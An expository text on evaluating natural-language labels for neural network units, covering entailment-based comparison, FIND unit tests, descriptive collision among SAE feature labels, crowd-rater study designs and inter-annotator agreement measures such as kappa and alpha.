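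Hierarchical scores are hard to use for unit labels mainly because each label must first be placed in the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 model answers about species by hand and compared several automatic methods with their choices. The best method picked the same node as they did for 47% of the answers. Labels such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" don't correspond to any node in the tree.

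### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "This is a field sparrow" entails "This is a bird", but not the reverse. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two texts as equivalent if each entails the other, and tests this by asking a language model whether one answer entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Asking whether a label entails the reference, and whether the reference entails the label, can sort labels into broader, narrower and equivalent without a taxonomy.

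| Does the label entail the reference? | Does the reference entail the label? | Label for "road transport" | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "transport by road" | Same meaning |
| No | Yes | "transport" | Broader |
| Yes | No | "buses" | Narrower |
| No | No | "air transport", "traffic jams" | Neither contains the other |

Asking only whether the label entails the reference is not enough to tell a broader label from an unrelated one. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that "neutral" covers both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs in which the second text is just more specific than the first. A model should therefore answer "neutral" for the broader label "transport", and it may well give the same answer for the unrelated label "goldfish".

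The wording of the question can reverse which label entails the other. "This picture shows a bus" entails "This picture shows road transport", so the narrower label entails the broader one. But "the unit activates on all road transport" entails "the unit activates on all buses", which is the opposite direction. Statements about a single input avoid this problem.

The word "and" causes a similar reversal for polysemantic units. A picture of dog faces and cupcakes is a picture of dog faces, so the reference "dog faces and cupcakes" appears to entail the label "dog faces", which makes the label look broader. But the unit responds to either one, so the reference should read "dog faces or cupcakes". With that wording, the label is correctly classed as narrower.

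Many pairs that differ in specificity also have no entailment in either direction. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) examined sentence pairs that annotators had marked for several relations, and found no entailment in 62% of the pairs in which one sentence was more specific. "Yellow school buses at night" is more specific than "aircraft", but neither implies the other. Scores also depend on how well the model judges entailment. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues included a small entailment model in their comparison, and its rank correlation with $hR$ was −0.20 for species and 0.19 for Wikidata concepts. It did well on closely related names and badly on distant ones. Current language models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would do.

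### Test inputs that separate two levels

A scorer can also check whether two descriptions lead to the same predictions about particular inputs. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around this idea, with more than 2,000 artificial functions whose behaviour the researchers chose. Of these, 140 each respond to one concept, such as transport, road transport, air transport or rail transport. Another 60 respond to either of two concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons, and 75 map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital.

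The concept functions run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model. The prompt tells it to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it is not, and the function returns

$$f(x) = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Averaged over the 140 concepts, the functions returned 0.85 for words that people had listed for the concept and 0.08 for words listed for other concepts. The planted concepts are therefore only approximate descriptions. In one run, the road-transport function returned 0.98 for "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.001 for "airplane". GPT-4, which was acting as the labeller and choosing the words to test, concluded that the function was selective for "ground transportation vehicles".

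To score a label like this one, Schwettmann and colleagues use what they call a unit test (borrowing a term from software testing):

1. An evaluator model receives the label and three candidate inputs. One candidate belongs to the function, and the other two come from randomly chosen functions of the same type.
2. The evaluator picks the candidate that best fits the label.
3. This happens ten times per function, with different candidates. The label's score is the share of correct picks, and guessing would give one third.

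They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B as the evaluator, because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI might retire the version they used. The table shows how often each model picked the right candidate when it received the true description, so a perfect evaluator would score 1. (The string functions do things like reversing a word.)

| Type of function | Vicuna-13B before fine-tuning | Vicuna-13B after fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
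|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.390 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| Relations | 0.400 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.952 |
| Strings | 0.345 | 0.956 | 0.680 | 0.900 |

The fine-tuned model's small lead over GPT-4 may come from its training, which used 30,000 test items built from descriptions of the same functions, so a comparison with people is more informative. Three crowd workers did the evaluator's task for 25 concept functions and 25 relations, using labels that GPT-4 had written. The workers averaged 0.708 for concepts and 0.700 for relations, and the evaluator averaged 0.660 and 0.715. Scores for individual functions also agreed closely, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The evaluator can stand in for people on this task, but this does not show that the task detects every error in a label.

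Schwettmann and colleagues report that the unit test is more sensitive to small differences between descriptions than asking a model to compare them directly. When they asked GPT-4 to compare "transportation" with "road transportation", it judged that the two described the same function. They give examples but do not measure how much more sensitive the unit test is.

Whether the test separates these labels depends on the wrong candidates, or *distractors*. Suppose the candidates are "lorry", "Athena" and "GPU". An evaluator will pick "lorry" if the label is "transport", "road transport", "buses" or even "traffic jams", because the label only has to fit "lorry" better than it fits two unrelated candidates.

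Random distractors usually fit neither "transport" nor "road transport". Of the 139 other single concepts in FIND, about six concern transport off the road: air transport, rail transport, aircraft, airports, spacecraft and sailing. If the distractors were drawn evenly from those 139, an item would have roughly an 8.5% chance of including one of the six. About 41% of ten-item tests would include none of them, and on those tests a perfect evaluator would give "transport" and "road transport" the same score.

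A partial label of a polysemantic unit loses only a few points. If the ten correct candidates are split evenly between two concepts, a judge whose label names only one concept can identify five of them and guess at the other five, for an expected score of about 0.67.

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the unit test is lenient towards vague labels. Some of their relation functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America. The GPT-4 labeller almost never discovered these exceptions, yet its labels scored slightly higher on those functions than on functions without exceptions. Only two of the ten items tested the exception, and Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more such items.

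Closer distractors would expose broad labels. If the candidates are "lorry", "helicopter" and "ferry", the label "transport" fits all three, so the evaluator has to guess. Ma and colleagues use a related method for SAE features, testing labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

Close distractors do not help detect narrow labels, because "lorry" is still the best match for the label "buses". Detecting narrow labels requires separate yes/no questions about each input.

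| Test input | Fits "road transport"? | Fits "transport"? | Fits "buses"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lorry | Yes | Yes | No |
| A helicopter | No | Yes | No |
| A goldfish | No | No | No |

The lorry fits the reference but not the narrow label, and the helicopter fits the broad label but not the reference. The bus fits all three descriptions and the goldfish fits none, so neither helps to tell them apart. To compare two descriptions, a scorer should therefore look for inputs that fit one but not the other. A language model can propose such inputs from the descriptions alone.

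### One description for many units

A reference can also be too broad. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. McCann uses the term *descriptive collision* for labels that may be true of a feature but do not distinguish it from others.

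McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of $N = 722$ features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, the label supplies on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

which is 6.65 bits here. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). The true loss is probably larger, since McCann compared exact strings, and "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels.

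Features can correctly share a label, because a network may well represent the same concept in several places. The "plural nouns" features are spread over many layers and components, and McCann accepts that this could explain some of the repetition. But the researchers describe some of the "plural nouns" features in their notes as active in algebra or in scientific text, which shows that those features did differ. Ten features labelled "she" also come from a single place in one model, so repetition across layers cannot explain their shared label.

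Reference-based scoring rewards broad labels when many features share the same reference description. A labeller that returned "plural nouns" for every feature would match the reference exactly for 14% of this collection. A labeller that wrote "plural nouns in algebra" for a feature active mainly in algebra would fail exact match and appear too narrow under set-based recall, even though its label described the feature better than the reference did.

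Behaviour-based scores can also miss the problem, because they usually test one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature $f$ with several neighbours, which are other features active on many of the same texts. For each neighbour $g$, the method pairs texts that activate $f$ but not $g$ with texts that activate $g$ but not $f$. A language model rates how likely each text is to activate a feature with $f$'s label, and the score is the share of pairs in which the text for $f$ gets the higher rating. If "plural nouns" fits $f$ and its neighbours equally well, the score is about 0.5. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary behaviour-based score, and has not yet tested the method on real labels.

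The less demanding of McCann's proposals is to divide a label's behaviour-based score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, even for features that respond to plural nouns in general. A labeller could avoid the penalty by varying its wording, for example by writing "nouns in the plural" for some features and "plural forms of nouns" for others.

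## Human raters as scorers of labels

Human judgement is an obvious standard for checking automatic scores. People can see that "nouns in the plural" and "plural forms of nouns" mean the same thing, and they understand "not", tell opposites apart and need no taxonomy to compare labels. But studies give people quite different tasks, most of which involve no reference description.

### Four tasks for raters

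| Task | What the rater sees | What the answers measure | Reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the fit | A label and the unit's exemplars | How well the label describes the inputs that activate the unit most | No |
| Choose the best | Several labels and the exemplars | Which label fits better than its rivals | No |
| Compare meanings | A label and a reference | Whether the two texts mean the same | Yes |
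| Mark the concept | A label and a mixture of inputs | Which inputs contain the labelled concept | No |

Raters score a label against a reference only when they compare the meanings of the two, so this task needs a dependable reference. Few hidden units have one, and the crowd studies of CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and several later labelling methods all used the other tasks.

When raters mark the concept, researchers score the label indirectly by comparing the marks with the unit's activations. They could also compare the marks with those made for a reference description, which would make the score reference-based.

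### Ratings of the top images

Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 randomly chosen units and found a good match for 65.5% of them on average, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. It is hard to say whether 65.5% is good, because they designed the labeller they were judging. They also note that not every unit corresponds to a clear concept, so even a perfect labeller would fall short of 100%.

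For a smaller set of examples, they graded each label as matching the unit's top five images, matching but too generic, or not matching. The middle grade records an error that a yes/no judgement would miss. They also ran a crowd study in the usual format, in which workers see a unit's top images and rate how well a label matches them.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used this format to compare their labeller, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), with three others. They took 200 units from each of four layers of the image classifier ResNet-50, and 50 from each of four layers of the smaller ResNet-18. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk assessed each unit, which gave 3,000 responses. Each worker saw four labels, such as "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns", alongside the ten images that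 activated the unit most. The worker rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each label accurately described most of the images, then chose the best label.

| Labeller | ResNet-50: mean rating | ResNet-50: chosen as best | ResNet-18: mean rating | ResNet-18: chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
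| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

A rating of 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so the average label from Network Dissection or MILAN was rated barely above neutral. DnD's lead looks larger in the choices than in the ratings because a labeller can win most of the choices by being slightly better each time. The choice also had no "none of these" option, so a label could win by being the least bad. If two labellers return nearly the same label, they split the votes for it.

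DnD beat CLIP-Dissect on these hidden units, although CLIP-Dissect's labels had been closer to the class names of ImageNet's output units.

The choice of images may have affected the result. Bai and colleagues showed the images with the highest average activation, as CLIP-Dissect does. They acknowledge that images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better, and that no choice is fair to every labeller.

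### Why the top images are not enough

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that the share of top images that fit a label is the label's recall, so a label isn't penalized for being too broad. In the earlier collection of 1,000 images, the unit activates equally on the 40 images of road transport and on nothing else. If "objects" fits 900 images, including those 40, it has perfect recall even though the unit activates on only 40 of the 900.

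| Label | Images that fit | Share of the 40 active images that fit | Correlation with the unit over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "road transport" | 40 | 100% | 1.00 |
| "transport" | 100 | 100% | 0.61 |
| "objects" | 900 | 100% | 0.07 |
| "buses" | 10 | 25% | 0.49 |

Human raters are less literal than this calculation, and many would probably mark "objects" down for being vague, especially with a better label beside it. But even a careful rater has no grounds for rejecting "transport", because nothing on the screen shows that aircraft do not activate the unit.

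Top images can also favour labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds most strongly to buses and less strongly to lorries, all ten images may show buses. Raters would then give "buses" a perfect rating because they never see that the unit also responds to lorries.

### Sampling images from the whole collection

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd study that used the marking task to avoid both problems. Workers saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers then estimated the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set:

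$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is the mark for that image, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Marking every image would be too expensive. At $0.06 per task, or $0.004 per image, having three raters mark all 50,000 images would cost $600 per label. A small random sample would not work either, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

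The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The estimate varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its term in the sum:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

Nobody knows $\bar{c}_i$ before the raters have marked the images, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, supplies a guess. The final sampling probabilities mix this informed distribution with a uniform one, $p$:

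$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Each sampled image is weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn counts for a hundredth as much. This keeps the estimate unbiased. Because of the uniform part, every image can be drawn, including those SigLIP gets wrong, and no image has a weight above 5.

For the road-transport unit and the label "transport", the term $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$ is about 14.7 for a lorry, −0.61 for a helicopter and 0.07 for a goldfish. If a much larger collection had the same proportions and SigLIP guessed every image correctly, a sample of 180 would contain about 125 images of road transport, 10 of other transport and 45 of neither. Without the ten images of other transport, the marks would match the activations perfectly and "transport" would get a correlation of 1. Including them lowers the estimate to about 0.61, which shows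 that the label is too broad.

### Correcting for rater error

Workers made the wrong decision about 23% of the time when the researchers checked them against ImageNet's labels. For a rare concept, that error rate can produce far more false positives than true positives. If one rater judged each of 50,000 images and the concept appeared in 50 of them, raters would correctly mark about 38 images as containing the concept and wrongly mark about 11,500.

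The study used three raters per image and combined their answers by Bayes' rule. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that the concept is present, each rater errs at rate $\eta$, and $\beta$ is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, then the image's mark is

$$c = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\eta = 0.23$ and the study's fixed prior of $\beta = 0.05$, three yes votes out of three give a mark of 0.66, and two out of three give 0.15. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes.

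The researchers also tried a version that replaces the fixed $\beta$ with SigLIP's estimate for each image. This version was more accurate in tests, but it gives SigLIP a lot of influence. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.99, the mark is still 0.73 when all three raters say the concept is absent.

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that its sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 and its aggregation method reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. The main study scored labels from five labellers for 100 units in each of two models, giving 1,000 pairs of unit and label. With 180 images and three raters, each pair cost $2.16, and the whole study cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and a majority vote would have cost about $90,000.

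The estimated correlations are moderately accurate. In a test on ten ResNet-50 units whose correct correlations were known, the chosen budget gave an average error of around 25% with the fixed prior and 20% with SigLIP's estimates. An average over 100 units is more reliable than the score of any one label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues gave more optimistic estimates in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They put the rater error rate at 13% and the saving at a factor of 150, from $108,000 to $720. They expected errors of only 16% and 12% with two raters and 90 images per pair. Their test used five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". The 2026 test used twice as many units and twice as many images per unit, and its estimates were worse even though it collected three times as many ratings. Error rates from a few easy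 concepts may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a study.

### Which labeller came first

The researchers first ran an automatic evaluation in which SigLIP marked the concepts, then chose five of the labellers for the crowd study, dropping Network Dissection and MILAN. The five were CLIP-Dissect; DnD; INVERT, which picks from a data set's class names; MAIA, an LLM agent that can edit and generate images to test its hypotheses; and Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", but it could use only one concept in this comparison.

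The table gives average correlations for units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and of a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of image model. "Fixed" and "SigLIP" refer to the prior.

| Labeller | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT, fixed | ViT, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
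| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the size of its lead depended on the prior. On the ViT, it led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with SigLIP's estimates but by only 0.008 with the fixed prior, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.43$). Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. Using SigLIP 2 instead hardly changed the ranking, but SigLIP 2 is a successor to SigLIP, so this is not a very independent check.

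A test without raters supports ranking Linear Explanations first. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers found the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well that unit detected the class. Units chosen by their Linear Explanations labels were the best detectors on all three collections, although on one their lead over those chosen by CLIP-Dissect labels was only 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

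*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the result to what each method optimises. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five that tries to fit a unit's whole range of activations, which is what correlation over all images measures. The two LLM-based methods, DnD and MAIA, concentrate on the top images, which can make their labels too specific. The quality of their labels also varied more from unit to unit.

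DnD had clearly beaten CLIP-Dissect when raters saw only the top ten images. In the new study, it fell behind CLIP-Dissect on the ViT, and the two tied on ResNet-50 with the fixed prior. The change of task is a likely reason. Other possible reasons are that the new study covered only late layers and ran DnD with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of GPT-3.5.

Even the best average scores are low, partly because many ResNet-50 units are polysemantic and no single concept can describe them well. One unit, for example, activates for both trains and invertebrates. Rater error also lowers the scores. A few ViT units scored much higher, with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only for ibex and mountain goats.

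### Knowledge, attention and quality controls

Crowd workers seldom have specialist knowledge, which Oikarinen and colleagues warn may favour simple labels over equally good complex ones. Suppose two labels each fit 10% of the images and have a true correlation of 0.5 with their units. If a single rater errs 5% of the time on the familiar label and 23% on the unfamiliar one, the measured correlations will be about 0.39 and 0.18. The formula for combining ratings does not remove this bias, because it uses the same error rate for every label. The researchers tried estimating a separate rate for each image and concept, but the results were slightly worse, possibly because even nine ratings per image were too few.

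Bai and colleagues encouraged workers to look up unfamiliar words in a dictionary or an image search, but workers had little incentive to do so because they earned $0.08 per response however long it took. In the 2026 study, a task of 15 images took about 15 seconds, and one second per image is enough time to recognise a dog but hardly enough to decide whether it is a Norfolk terrier.

Studies can use several controls, each of which detects a different kind of bad answer.

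| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record or entry test | People with a history of careless work, or who misunderstand the task | Haste later on |
| Two questions whose answers should agree | Some random clicking | The same rating for every label |
| The same item shown twice | Answers that change at random | Mistakes the rater makes both times |
| Items with a known answer | Careless and ignorant raters alike | Trouble with concepts that have no known answer |
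| Several raters per item | Independent slips | Misunderstandings that raters share |

Bai and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, as did the 2026 study. The crowd workers who captioned units for MILANNOTATIONS also had to pass a short test. The 23% error rate shows that a good record does not guarantee accurate marks, though some of the marks counted as errors may have been correct because ImageNet's labels also contain mistakes.

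Bai and colleagues also discarded any response in which the label chosen as best was not among those the worker had rated highest, which left 2,187 of 3,000. A worker who answered at random would still pass this consistency check 36% of the time, and one who rated every label 5 would always pass. The check may also remove thoughtful answers. If eight of ten images show terriers and all ten show animals, a worker can reasonably agree more strongly with "animals" and still choose "terriers" as the best description.

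Extra raters help most when their mistakes are independent. If three raters each make independent mistakes 23% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time. But if none of them knows what an ibex looks like, they may all make the same mistake, and the majority vote will not reveal it.

Blinding raters helps prevent favouritism. In a smaller comparison of versions of DnD, Bai and colleagues used volunteers who did not know which version had produced which label. The researchers also excluded units that the raters considered uninterpretable. This makes the remaining ratings easier to interpret, but their average does not measure how the labeller handles difficult units.

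*Beyond Top Activations* reports that SigLIP's error, when used alone, was only about 15% higher in relative terms than that of the human study. In the test on ten units, SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label combined with the fixed prior. The main study collected 540 ratings per label, and with that many, the ratings were more useful combined with SigLIP than in place of it. But the concepts for the test units were ImageNet classes or groups of classes, most of which SigLIP recognises well. It may be a much weaker substitute for human raters on a label like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

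Better raters are another option. Three of the researchers marked images for the ten test units and agreed with one another far more often than the crowd workers did.

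## Disagreement among annotators about what a unit encodes

People who describe the same unit independently seldom use the same words, and sometimes they mean different things. If their descriptions serve as references, a label's score depends partly on who wrote the reference. *Inter-annotator agreement* is the extent to which people who label the same item independently give the same answer. Low agreement can come from haste, unclear instructions, or the unit itself. For example, the unit may respond to two things, and each person may have noticed only one.

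### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is $P_o$, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Two people who say "yes" to almost everything will agree often, whatever they are looking at. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes several ways to correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

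Here $P_e$ is the agreement the two annotators would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 labels matches its reference, and they disagree about ten, each accepting five that the other rejects.

| Labels | Both say yes | Both say no | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | $\kappa$ |
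|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Half good, half bad | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa is much lower when most of the labels are good. This is because two raters who each say yes 90% of the time would agree on 82% of labels by chance. A low kappa on a good labeller's output is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the observed agreement $P_o$ and the share of yes answers.

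Kappa needs two annotators and a fixed set of categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing answers. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance expected by chance. If the distance is 0 for the same category and 1 for different categories, alpha is very close to kappa when two annotators answer every item.

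### Alpha with a semantic distance

Nothing in the formula requires categories. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, applied alpha to translations, boxes drawn on images and other open-ended answers. All it takes is a distance $D(a,b)$ that works for any two answers. For captions of units, the two averages are

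$$D_o = \text{mean of } D(a,b) \text{ over pairs of captions for the same unit}$$

$$D_e = \text{mean of } D(a,b) \text{ over pairs of captions for different units}$$

Alpha estimates the disagreement expected by chance by comparing captions of different units. For example, two people might describe one unit as "the legs of animals" and "legs of birds and animals", and another as "red objects" and "bright red and yellow objects". With exact match, every pair has a distance of 1, so alpha is 0. If a semantic distance gives 0.20 and 0.30 for the pairs within a unit and an average of 0.90 for pairs across units, the average distance within units, $D_o$, is 0.25 and alpha is $1 - 0.25/0.90 = 0.72$.

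The value depends heavily on the distance function. Braylan and colleagues compared four distance functions on the same crowdsourced Japanese-to-English translations. They also computed their own measure, $\sigma$, which is the share of same-item distances so small that a chance pair would have a smaller distance less than 5% of the time.

| Distance based on | $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
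| Levenshtein (number of letters to change) | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| BLEU (shared words and phrases) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU (a version of BLEU for single sentences) | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

All four alphas fall below 0.667, which Krippendorff called the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable data, although Braylan and colleagues consider the translations mostly reliable. Alpha also ranks counting letters above GLEU, which makes little sense for translations. This happens because alpha compares two averages and does not account for how widely the distances spread. Two good translations of one sentence may be fairly far apart and still be much closer than translations of different sentences. $\sigma$ captures this and ranks the four distances in the expected order.

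Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that coefficients like alpha, which weight disagreements, suit many language tasks better than kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret. An alpha of 0.45 for unit captions would mean little to a reader who didn't know the distance function used and, ideally, the alpha that the same function gives on captions known to be good.

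### How far the MILANNOTATIONS captions agree

MILANNOTATIONS has three captions per unit, written by different crowd workers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an average BERTScore of 0.17 to 0.27 between captions of the same unit, depending on the network. The table compares these figures with two labellers' scores against the same captions. MILAN has two columns, one for a network absent from its training data and one for held-out units from a network whose other units it was trained on.

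| Network | Between annotators | Network Dissection | MILAN, unseen network | MILAN, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.26 | – | – | 0.49 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 0.24 | – | – | 0.52 |
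| DINO, ImageNet | 0.23 | – | 0.34 | – |

The 2022 paper suggests that agreement varies because some networks have clearer exemplars than others. Caption length does not explain the variation. Agreement is 0.25 for AlexNet on ImageNet and 0.17 for ResNet152 on Places365, though the captions for both average a little over five words.

These figures are close relatives of alpha. If the distance between two captions is 1 minus their BERTScore $F$, then

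$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1-F_o}{1-F_e} = \frac{F_o - F_e}{1 - F_e}$$

where $F_o$ is the average score for captions of the same unit and $F_e$ the average for captions of different units. This is BERTScore's own rescaling formula, with captions of other units as the baseline in place of random sentences. Captions of pictures probably resemble one another more than random sentences do. If the published scores are rescaled and captions of different units average 0.10 (an invented figure), an agreement of 0.25 corresponds to an alpha of only 0.17.

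The captions themselves look less discouraging than the numbers. Each row below contains the three captions for one unit.

| Captions | How they differ |
|---|---|
| "objects that are in pairs"; "two of the same object next to each other"; "the edge of two round things next to each other" | Mostly in wording, though the last is narrower |
| "the legs of animals"; "legs of birds and animals"; "upper portion of animal legs" | In how much of the leg, and which animals, they include |
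| "plaid shirts and trees"; "plaid shirts, trees, bushes"; "stripes and plaid shirts" | In which of several things they mention |
| "red objects"; "bright red and yellow objects"; "bright glowing areas that include yellow" | In whether colour or brightness matters |
| "chains, poles and animals"; "long, thin objects"; "brown snakes" | In whether they list the contents, name the shape or pick out one kind of object |

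The 2022 paper presents these as examples, so they do not show how common each kind of difference is. None of the captions in the five rows seem to come from inattentive annotators. The instruction to summarize everything in the highlighted regions may have caused some of the variation, because an annotator who takes it literally will list chains, poles and animals, while one who looks for a common property will write "long, thin objects".

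### Why a labeller can agree with people more than they agree with each other

MILAN's scores on unseen networks exceed the agreement between annotators by 0.10 to 0.14. This gap has three possible explanations that are more ordinary than MILAN describing units better than people do.

MILAN learned to predict what a person would write, and the most common answer agrees with people more often than a randomly chosen person does. If 60% of people would call a unit "dogs" and 40% would call it "animals", two random people agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A labeller that always outputs "dogs" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, even though it has no more information about the unit than the annotators do.

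The advantage can be larger with graded similarity. The limit on generic labels, the square root of the average cosine between references, also applies to the captions of a single unit, so if agreement between people were 0.25, a labeller could score up to 0.50. This is only a rough guide for BERTScore, which is not a cosine between whole texts, but nearly all of MILAN's scores fall within the limit. On AlexNet with ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and the limit would be 0.50. The only exception is BigGAN with Places365, where MILAN scored 0.52 and the limit would be 0.49. James cites Richie and colleagues (2022) for the general point that agreement between annotators is not a hard ceiling on a machine's performance.

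MILAN's labels are also shorter than the captions (2.7 words against 4.5) and use a smaller vocabulary (about 1,000 different words against 4,600). A short label can keep what the captions share and omit the details on which they differ, so it can score higher against each caption than the captions score against each other. Suppose two captions have four words each. In each caption, two words closely match a word in the other (a similarity of 0.95) and two do not (0.60). The BERTScore between the captions is 0.78. A label containing only the two shared words has a recall of 0.78 against either caption but a precision of 0.95, so its score is 0.85. If we also suppose a baseline of 0.60, the rescaled scores are 0.44 for the other person's caption and 0.63 for the short label.

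The number of references may matter too. If a label has a 25% chance of matching any one caption, and the chances are independent, its chance of matching at least one of three is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^3 = 0.58$$

The 2022 paper does not state whether MILAN's score for a unit is the average over the three captions or the best of the three. This choice could account for the whole gap. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.17 among a label's three scores would produce a difference of 0.10 to 0.14.

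A fairer comparison would leave out one annotator at a time and score both that person's caption and the label against the other two captions by the same rule. This would equalise the number of references, but typical or brief descriptions would still have an advantage. A study could estimate that advantage by asking a person to write a short summary of the three captions without seeing the images. If such summaries scored as high as MILAN's labels, MILAN's lead over the annotators would be weak evidence that it describes units well.

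Network Dissection's results suggest that exceeding human agreement is easy. On both versions of ResNet152, its one-word labels scored higher than the annotators' captions did against each other. DeViL, a later labeller from Dani and colleagues, scored slightly higher than MILAN. But once scores exceed human agreement, a further gain may only mean that a labeller predicts the typical caption better.

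### People judging other people's labels

To test Network Dissection on an AlexNet trained to recognise places, an older study by Bau and colleagues checked whether a new group of raters accepted descriptions that other people had written. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the details.

1. Three people each wrote a short phrase for a unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and stated how confident they were.
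2. The researchers kept one phrase per unit: the most common one if people agreed, and otherwise the one with the highest confidence.
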